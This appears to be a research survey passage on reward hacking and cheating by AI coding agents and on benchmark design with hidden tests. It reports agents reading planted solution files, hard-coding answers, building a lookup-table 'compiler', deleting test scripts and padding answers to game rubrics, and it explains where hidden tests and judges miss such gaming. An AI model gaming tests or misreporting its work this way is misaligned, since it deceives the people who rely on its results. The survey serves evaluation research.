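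### Asking agents not to cheat

A request for honest work, such as "do not cheat", may make an agent more careful about shortcuts in general, or it may make the agent avoid only the shortcuts it thinks someone is checking for.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested five agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, as if someone had left it there by accident, and recorded whether the agent opened those files. The prompts ranged from no warning to a ban on reading that particular folder. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent used the planted material. Each figure is based on 85 to 89 runs.

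| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

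For four of the agents, the general request roughly halved the rate, and more specific instructions brought it close to zero. Gemini used the planted files more often after the general request than with no instruction, although the increase could be due to chance. A vague rule leaves the agent to decide what counts as a violation. In one transcript, Gemini considered what "hacking vulnerability" might mean and decided that applying the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving.

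Some of the improvement in the other agents probably came from clearer instructions rather than a change in their honesty. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. An agent given no other instructions therefore broke no explicit rule by reading them. In one such run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. It seems harsh to count this as the same offence as secretly copying the answer.

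The monitoring also covers only the planted files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could exploit another weakness in a task and still count as honest. A rate of 0% after a ban on one folder shows that the agent obeyed the ban, but not whether it would have left a different shortcut alone.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of games such as Wordle, found a similar pattern with less specific wording. All five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it forbade hacking, but the ban didn't eliminate cheating. The researchers also pressured the models to win, in the most extreme case by telling them that their existence depended on it. Pressure made little difference overall, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less as it increased. With ten games for each combination of model,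 game and type of prompt, small effects would be hard to detect.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what agents do when honest work cannot pass the tests. The researchers altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the specification, and let the agents see the tests. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

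Researchers tried four prompts on 103 programming problems with contradictory tests. In the two loosest, they told the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, and in one of these they also asked it to pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told the model to look for tests that conflicted with the specification, and to stop and explain the problem if it found any. With either loose prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the problems. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%.

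On the original problems, where the tests were correct, the prompt made no significant difference to performance. An evaluator who looked only at those scores would have missed a large difference in behaviour. The strictest prompt describes almost exactly the situation the researchers had created, so its success is better evidence that GPT-5 follows specific instructions than that a general appeal to honesty works.

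Wording mattered less on tasks from real software projects. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the agents flag a task for a human and stop had a much larger effect on OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Part of the reason "Do not cheat" works so poorly may be that it gives no instructions for a task the agent can't finish.

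Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests, which reduced successful cheating to almost nothing but lowered scores on the original tasks. The drop in cheating was close to inevitable, since an agent can hardly satisfy a false test it has never seen, so it is weak evidence about whether the agent was still willing to cheat. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored scores on the original tasks and stopped some of the cheating, but not the kinds that don't involve editing the test files.

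Newer models still cheat, though how often depends on the test. When the Terminal Bench researchers ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. If models had one general level of honesty, these rankings should agree more closely. An instruction that discourages one shortcut may therefore have no effect on another.

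### A way to measure the leak

None of these experiments measures how much of a gain comes from criteria leakage. To do that, an evaluator would have to check whether some qualities that don't count towards the score also improve.

The evaluator could start with a list of qualities that good work should have and arrange them in pairs. The two qualities in a pair should matter about equally, be about equally hard to achieve, and appear about equally often in the agents' normal work. A coin toss decides which of the two will count. The designers then write their prompt in the usual way, knowing which qualities the grader will score. Agents attempt the tasks with and without the request, and the evaluator checks every quality on the list. The leak is the difference between the two gains:

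leak = (S₁ − S₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

S is the average result on the scored qualities, and U is the average on the unscored ones. The subscript 0 means without the request, and 1 means with it. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Prompt (invented figures) | Scored qualities | Unscored qualities | Gain in scored | Gain in unscored | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 50 | 50 | | | |
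| General request | 60 | 59 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Specific request | 80 | 52 | 30 | 2 | 28 |

The general request improves nearly everything by the same amount, so the higher score reflects better work overall, whereas the specific request mostly improves what the grader checks.

The specific request still produces better work than the general one. Suppose the grader scores four of ten qualities, as in the example from the theory of hidden criteria. The average over all ten is 63.2 with the specific request and 59.4 with the general one, so the specific request is better for someone who only wants good work. It is worse for an evaluator, because the score is 80, almost 17 points above the true average. With the general request, the score is less than a point too high.

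Small leaks would take many checks to detect. If each of the four averages comes from n independent yes-or-no checks and is near 50%, the standard error of the estimated leak is about 1/√n. With 400 checks per average, that is five percentage points, so a leak of 28 points would be obvious but a leak of one point could not be distinguished from noise. Even with 10,000 checks per average, the standard error would be one point, as large as the leak itself. Giving agents the same tasks with and without the request should help, because differences in difficulty between tasks then partly cancel out.

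The coin toss that picks the scored qualities has to come before anyone writes the prompt. If it comes afterwards, the prompt can favour those qualities only by luck, so the expected leak is zero whatever the prompt contains. Repeating the toss after the experiment would show, with little extra work, how large a "leak" chance alone can produce.

Choosing the unscored qualities for comparison is harder than the arithmetic, because the right choice depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Suppose a prompt asks for secure code and the grader tests for ten common vulnerabilities. The request may leak nothing compared with ten other vulnerabilities, because it encourages the agent to avoid them all, but it may leak a great deal compared with speed or accessibility. A security benchmark should use other vulnerabilities for the comparison, and a general engineering benchmark should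 use other kinds of quality.

Some existing benchmarks would need only modest changes. Orlanski and colleagues could list a random half of their 137 wasteful patterns in the prompt and see whether the other half also became rarer. Zhao and colleagues would need to change more, because 92% of their tasks target only one type of weakness. They would have to test the same code for other weaknesses to see whether naming one makes the agent neglect the others.

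For honest conduct, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* could include a second shortcut that the prompt never mentions. If banning the first folder also made agents avoid the second shortcut, they would have understood the purpose of the ban. If they used the second shortcut as often as before, they would have learned only which folder to avoid. The two shortcuts would need to be matched carefully, given how differently GLM-5.2 behaved on two tests of cheating.

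### Real users ask for quality too

The simplest way to prevent this kind of leak is to delete every request for quality from the prompt, but the test may stop resembling real use. People ask agents to be careful, and a company may give its agents standing instructions about security or style. An agent that responds well to such requests is more useful than one that ignores them, and a benchmark without them can't measure this difference.

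Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had a model write the feature requests and told it to mention neither security nor the hidden tests, reasoning that people who vibe code are typically unaware of the risks. But the agents in their main experiments also received the general security reminder. The results therefore apply to cases where the user doesn't ask for security but the agent is reminded of it elsewhere in its instructions. Such cases may be common, but they differ from those where the agent gets no security guidance at all.

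The Terminal Bench researchers consider a general request not to hack to be the most realistic of their five conditions. A designer can always forbid cheating, but can't name a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. The Terminal Bench 3 developers already tell agents not to cheat or look up solutions online.

Designers can keep a realistic request but limit what it reveals by using the same wording in every task. If every GameLogicBench task included the banned phrase "don't hardcode", the phrase wouldn't distinguish one task from another, though it would still hint at what the benchmark as a whole rewards. Tasks that penalise needless caution, like the restraint cases in sudo L7, would make that hint harder to exploit.

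Running the benchmark both with and without the request for secure code would be more informative, though it would take about twice as many runs. The score without the request shows whether the agent attends to security unprompted, and the difference between the scores shows how much a user gains by asking. If an evaluator can run only one version, the choice should depend on the test's purpose. A company that already instructs its agents to write secure code should test them with those instructions, but a test meant to protect people who would never think to ask should leave them out.

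## Experiments that compare a score the agent can see with one it cannot

An evaluator can use two measures instead of varying the prompt, showing the agent one to work towards and grading the finished work with the other. An agent that did the job should score well on both, while one that worked only towards the visible measure should score worse on the hidden one.

Researchers usually report the difference as a gap:

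gap = V − H

V is the share of visible tests that the work passes, and H is the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. Che and colleagues made such a comparison in GameLogicBench by regrading submissions on the preview scenario alone, but they present the preview to agents only as a debugging aid. In other experiments, the visible tests are the agent's target.

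### Features tested alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents write 30 large programs from scratch. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification covers these combinations and includes a warning that the program will have to handle them, so the evaluator hides test cases but not requirements.

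The experiment included about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which was tested with several models. In each run, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. Nearly every agent eventually passed almost all the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

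Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length was a weak predictor (R² = 0.21). Gaps were also larger for weaker models, as ranked by MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as reward hacking, but neither trend is good evidence that agents tried to game the tests. When V is close to 100% in nearly every run, the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that the program fails. The two trends then mean that agents fail more of the difficult tests when the model is weaker or the program is longer, which we would expect even if no agent tried to game them.

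Individual programs are more informative.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed on other tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

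The program in the top row is a clear case of gaming. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test and returned the stored output. Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, but the search program selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The search program is therefore partly responsible, since it would have selected the table whatever the agent intended.

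Such exploits were rare. In the most common failure, shown in the bottom row, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

Claude's C Compiler is a useful baseline because it can't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Because 61 of the 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid code, a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would have a gap of about 20 points. Half of the hidden tests came from the suite that guided the development of Claude's C Compiler, so its gap might otherwise have been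 larger.

GameLogicBench did not show how much of the hidden tests' benefit comes from hiding them and how much from their broader coverage. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. On one database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. If agents had been neglecting combinations only because no visible test checked them, the gap should have shrunk more consistently, so many agents probably couldn't make the features work together.

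More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap either. In an earlier version of the work, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured each piece alone, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of gaming helped in some versions of this experiment but hurt in others.

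### How a bug and a trick can produce the same gap

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Its examples include a program that one of its models wrote for a puzzle about poison in a video game. The program receives the times of several attacks and how many seconds each one poisons the victim, and must calculate the total time poisoned. If a new attack lands before the poison wears off, the overlapping seconds count only once.

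In all three visible tests, the attacks are too far apart to overlap. For example, four-second attacks at seconds 1, 5 and 9 last 12 seconds in total. The model's program tried to handle overlaps but got the arithmetic wrong. We can compare that program with two invented ones, assuming every hidden test has overlapping attacks.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests, with overlaps | New tests, without overlaps |
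|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to handle overlaps but has a bug | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Multiplies the number of attacks by the duration | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stores the three visible answers | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All three programs have a gap of 100 points. New tests of the same kind as the visible ones expose the program that stores answers, because it has no stored answer for attacks at seconds 2, 7 and 12, but they don't distinguish the other two. Reading the code shows that one of those two attempts the whole problem and the other does not, but it may not show why. The agent that wrote the multiplication may have overlooked overlaps, or it may have known about them and noticed that the visible tests never checked them. The transcript might show which explanation is right.

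Sometimes the code alone is enough to show that a model gamed the visible tests. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models had to write a function that finds the largest divisor of a given number, excluding the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model wrote a function that always returns 1 and explained in a comment that it had overridden the implementation to make the test pass.

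An evaluator can make the gap more informative by splitting it in two:

V − H = (V − F) + (F − H)

F is the pass rate on fresh tests of the same kind as the visible ones. V − F is large when the agent has fitted its program to the particular tests it saw, and F − H is large when the program works only on the kinds of cases those tests cover. For the compiler that looked up its answers, almost all of the 97-point gap would be in V − F. For the database with disconnected features, most of the 65-point gap would probably be in F − H. SpecBench doesn't report F, so its gaps can't be separated into these two parts.

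A company deciding whether to use the software may not care whether the agent couldn't do the work or avoided it, since the program is broken either way. This matters more to a developer trying to improve the agent, because the two problems need different remedies.

### Comparing hidden tests with other evidence

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting gaming: hidden tests, checks for changes to the test files, and language models that judged the agent's code. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agent could read, run and edit the rest. Because the split was random, the hidden tests were the same kind as the visible ones, so the gap between the two scores is close to V − F. A person reviewed the submissions that any method had flagged.

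Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI produced 14 submissions that passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were cases of gaming. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that works out the answer for small inputs and returns a fixed number for large ones.

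Suspicious submissions were less likely to be gaming when the problem's tests were sound. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that were wrong or accepted only one of several correct answers, and five of the seven gaming cases came from these. On the other 145 problems, only two of the nine suspicious submissions were gaming. The faulty tests also seem to have encouraged gaming. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine faulty problems, compared with one of the 145 sound ones. When a test requires a choice that the agent can't infer, hard-coding the expected answers may be the only way to pass.

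Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test, and some attempts at hard-coding were so poor that they failed even the visible tests. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents learned to give the most common answer in a set of maths questions. This also worked on the hidden questions because they had the same bias. A gap of zero between the visible and hidden scores therefore doesn't prove that the work is honest, and a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

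The model judges did better. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with every human verdict on the submissions from Codex and Claude Code, while GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The check for edited files mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after solving the problem. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to the judges, and they used only a judge when they later compared more models.

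This comparison somewhat overstates how well the judges did. People mostly reviewed submissions that some method had flagged, so gaming that escaped every method would not count as a miss. Contest programs are also short, and model judges did much worse on the larger projects in ImpossibleBench. Hidden tests cost less than judges and are harder to mislead with text planted in the code. The conclusion also covers only the use of hidden tests to detect gaming. In grading, they caught all nine of the faulty programs for sound problems, which would otherwise have passed.

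A gap between the visible and hidden scores is easier to interpret when the researcher has planted the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build models that make predictions from tables of data. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as one customer, and each source has its own random offset. The same sources appear in the training data and the visible test data, so an agent can score well by looking up their offsets. The hidden data has only new sources, so the lookup is useless there, but it keeps a genuine pattern that a model can learn without the shortcut.

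On the two tasks with numerical predictions, prediction error rose from visible to hidden data by a median of about 1.0 in runs that the judges labelled as gaming, and by 0.01 in the others. Of those other runs, 72% did at least slightly worse on the hidden data, so a small gap is normal and a large one is more suspicious. The judges saw the hidden scores before labelling the runs, so their labels don't independently confirm that a large gap indicates gaming.

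An agent could also see the lookup as legitimate, since many real businesses make predictions about returning customers. But warning agents against overlapping sources and similar shortcuts lowered the gaming rate only from 60% to 54%. Another judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs labelled as gaming. This finding is stronger evidence about what the agents were doing than the gap between the visible and hidden scores.

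### How cheating starts in training and spreads

The agents in these experiments learned nothing lasting from their scores. Training, by contrast, uses the score to change the model, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the visible measure and keep doing so afterward.

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on a small arithmetic game in which it must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with the numbers, the target and its answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. The model can pass the test by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test so that it always passes, or changing the target to a number it can reach. A separate check, which doesn't affect the reward, shows whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

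When the researchers trained eight small open-weight models this way, only two learned to cheat. They then tried a common preliminary step, in which a model imitates worked solutions from a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Some of these passed because o4-mini had rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer. They made up about 1.2% of the collection, fewer than 200 examples.

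Right after imitating the collection, the models almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then amplified the few examples of cheating they had been trained on. Qwen2.5-7B had not cheated when trained by reinforcement learning alone, but after both stages it cheated on 96% of puzzles and solved fewer of them honestly than before. The result varied between models, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated.

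The cheating also spread to other tasks. The researchers tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. They objected to relying on the gap between visible and hidden scores, so they used a model judge to look for hard-coded answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be cheating rose after training from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for its coding version. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were 10–14%.

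In training, Qwen2.5-7B had cheated by rewriting the test, while on HumanEval the models hard-coded the visible answers, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick. But the HumanEval and training prompts had nearly the same wording and layout, and both specified that only passing the test would count. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the cheating would spread to tasks that look different.

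The best remedy was to remove the cheating examples before the imitation step. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Telling the model not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the share of puzzles it solved honestly fell to about 40% with a mild warning and to zero with a strict one. Removing the examples worked because the researchers had an exact check that didn't depend on the editable test, but developers rarely have such a check for realistic tasks.

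Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the tests would have blocked this route to cheating. A model could still learn what a hidden grader rewards.

### Learning a rubric from its scores

A model can learn a grader's preferences without reading the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers trained to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

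The researchers then tested the model on new questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and measured its "coverage" and "appropriateness". Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on general criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly.

| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
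|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the proposed remedy | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the usual weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28. The model had never seen the rubrics for these questions, so it must have learned habits that earn points on medical rubrics in general. Its answers became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

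When the reward is a sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water carry the same weight, the model gains as much from the reminder, which is much easier to produce. The researchers tested this before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

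ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of medical care, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. A group earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In a group of three, if the model meets each of the other two criteria 90% of the time, meeting the third earns the group's points 81% of the time. If it meets each of the others only 10% of the time, meeting the third earns the points 1% of the time. Meeting an easy criterion in isolation is therefore worth little, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring rewards the tenth quality much more than the fifth.

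ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28 lost points but left the model well below its starting score. A single overall score for the unchanged list did equally well, so the special groups and failure clauses don't seem to be necessary in medicine. They helped more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2. The sum didn't always do harm, since appropriateness in creative writing rose by 16 points. Models also did all the scoring, but two judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained medical model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

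*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same reversal earlier. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The paper attributes this to rubrics that omit important faults. Combining the criteria differently recovered only about a third of the loss, so missing criteria may well account for much of the rest.

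In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward less predictable by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. They compared the inexpensive judge that supplied the reward with a stronger one that applied the same rubrics to separate test questions. Without dropout, the gap between the two judges' scores on medical questions grew from 29 to 44 points during training. For the largest model, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Most of the smaller models gained less.

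Dropout resembles Ederer and colleagues' coin toss, which depends on the agent being risk-averse, and reinforcement learning doesn't normally make models risk-averse. Yang and colleagues show that dropout mainly adds noise and leaves the average incentive essentially unchanged. Over many steps, the model is still rewarded for every criterion, which may explain why dropout slowed the decline without stopping it.

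### Tuning an agent without grades

Developers also tune the scaffold around a model, often called a harness, by changing its instructions and tools and keeping the changes that work. If they judge each change by its benchmark score, the scaffold can overfit to the test even though the model doesn't change. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), AI systems improved agents for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In almost every run, they replaced the model's decisions with a fixed program, so the final agent never called a model. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final hidden score was below the best visible score in 115 of 162 runs, although this could reflect harder hidden tasks as well as overfitting.

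Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, tried tuning an agent scaffold without grades. The scaffold divides the work among a planner, a worker and a reviewer, each with written instructions. A setup agent runs the scaffold on some of the benchmark's tasks, reads the outputs and transcripts, and rewrites the instructions. The setup agent gets no scores or reference answers and can't read the grader's code. People then check its edits for anything specific to one task or to the grading. In one typical edit, it told the reviewer to work out the key medical facts from the original conversation instead of trusting the plan.

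Withholding grades stops the criteria from leaking through repeated scoring, but the setup agent can still infer much about them. Its instructions tell it to "Judge the way the hidden grader would", to work out what the benchmark rewards from the public structure of its rubric, and to search the benchmark's public documents for scoring rules, such as penalties for long answers. The instructions forbid it to look up the rubrics for individual tasks, but it has web access, and nothing else prevents it from doing so.

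One of the benchmarks, HealthBench Professional, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. An answer of 4,000 characters therefore loses about six points. "Be concise" is sensible advice for anyone writing to a busy doctor, but an agent that knows the formula can judge whether another paragraph would gain more points than it loses. The criteria have then leaked to the agent, even though nobody has shown it a grade.

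The tuned scaffold passed 83 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and scored 69.6 on HealthBench Professional. Joshi and colleagues report no run of the same scaffold with untuned instructions, so we can't tell how much the tuning contributed to either result. They compared the scaffold with direct answers on 53 of the medical tasks. With Claude Fable 5 as the main model, the scaffold averaged 19.9 points higher, but the median change was −1.5 points, and five tasks accounted for most of the gain. With Claude Opus 4.8, the scaffold averaged about one point lower.

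This comparison shows no sign that the scaffold exploited the length penalty. Before the adjustment for length, the Fable version beat the direct answer on 17 tasks, lost on 4 and tied on 32. After the adjustment, it won on 20 and lost on 33. Most of the ties became losses, presumably because its answers were longer.

The final evaluation also included the tasks used for tuning. These were a small share of the 525 medical tasks, but the 25 tuning runs could have covered up to 28% of Terminal-Bench. A cleaner experiment would tune one scaffold with only the tasks, another with the tasks and the public scoring documents, and a third with grades. It would then test all three on new tasks. The difference between the first two would show how much the public documents reveal about the grading criteria.

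## Audits of benchmarks with hidden tests

Audits of widely used benchmarks have found some hidden tests that pass bad work and many that fail good work, usually because they check something the task statement never mentioned. These errors matter for all the comparisons above, which treat the hidden score as the more trustworthy one. Researchers have examined the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks most closely.

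### How SWE-bench turns a project's history into tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. People report bugs and request features in public posts called issues. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved an issue. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was just before the fix.

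OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests that the agent must pass without seeing them. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the human developer's fix is in place, so passing it is meant to show that the agent has resolved the issue. The second set passes both before and after the developer's fix, and checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

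Building a benchmark this way takes little work, since the project's history supplies the task statement, a reference solution and the grader. But nobody wrote those materials as an exam. In one task, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" During the pull request, the developers decided to retire the option. The hidden test therefore checks that anyone who uses it gets a warning, in the exact words the developers chose. An agent that made the option work would fail, and so would one that added a warning in its own words.

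In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 38.3% for vague task statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. That figure probably overstates the share of flawed tasks, because one reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer independently objected to one good task in five, the rule would discard almost half of the good tasks. OpenAI accepted this to be more confident in the tasks that remained.

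The audit produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. GPT-4o's best score on it was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had probably been marking many correct solutions as wrong.

### Two flawed tasks that passed the screening

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks turned out to have serious flaws in their tests or statement. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation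 details that the statement didn't require. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the statement didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has a test that is too narrow. One of pylint's tools draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing it. If an agent gives its helper another name, or doesn't write one, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

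The hidden tests for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, cover more than the agent is asked to fix. The function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue given to the agent, the function missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, it did not return 0 for a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, even though 289 is 17 × 17. An agent can fix this by handling one more case. But the original pull request resolved three issues together, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

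In both tasks, the set of behaviours the tests check, which Yao and colleagues call B(T), includes some that are outside B(P), the set the statement requires. Adding one name to the pylint statement would make it fair and reveal very little. To make the SymPy task fair, the designers would have to describe two more jobs in the statement or delete the tests for them.

### How much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed?

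The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and a task whose test rejects good work is likely to be among them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. Of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit, probably few have tests that are too strict, because o3 passed these tasks reliably, though it may have passed some from memory. Many could have tests that are too lenient, since a lenient test makes a task easier to pass.

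Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, measured how much this kind of selection matters. They compared the issue with the pull request for all 500 tasks and found a mismatch in 68, or 13.6%. Using the results of 131 agents on the public leaderboard, they found mismatches in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, but in only 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved. Applying the rate for unsolved tasks to the whole benchmark would therefore overestimate the problem by a factor of three.

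The 13.6% is close to the 16.4% from OpenAI's audit, but the two studies counted different things. The largest group in Wang and colleagues' count is 30 tasks whose pull requests were incomplete or introduced new bugs, so the hidden tests may cover only part of a fix or treat a bug as correct behaviour. They found only one task whose tests required exact wording that the issue didn't give, whereas OpenAI's reviewers found 49 with tests that were too narrow. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

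Removing the 68 mismatched tasks raised the agents' pass rates by an average of 2.8 percentage points and changed the rank of 84 of the 131 agents, mostly by one or two places. The rank changes are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because many agents on a leaderboard this long have similar scores, and removing 68 sound tasks would also reorder them.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its designers had tried to prevent unfair grading. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote a clear problem statement for each task and a list of requirements that described the expected behaviour but not how to implement it.

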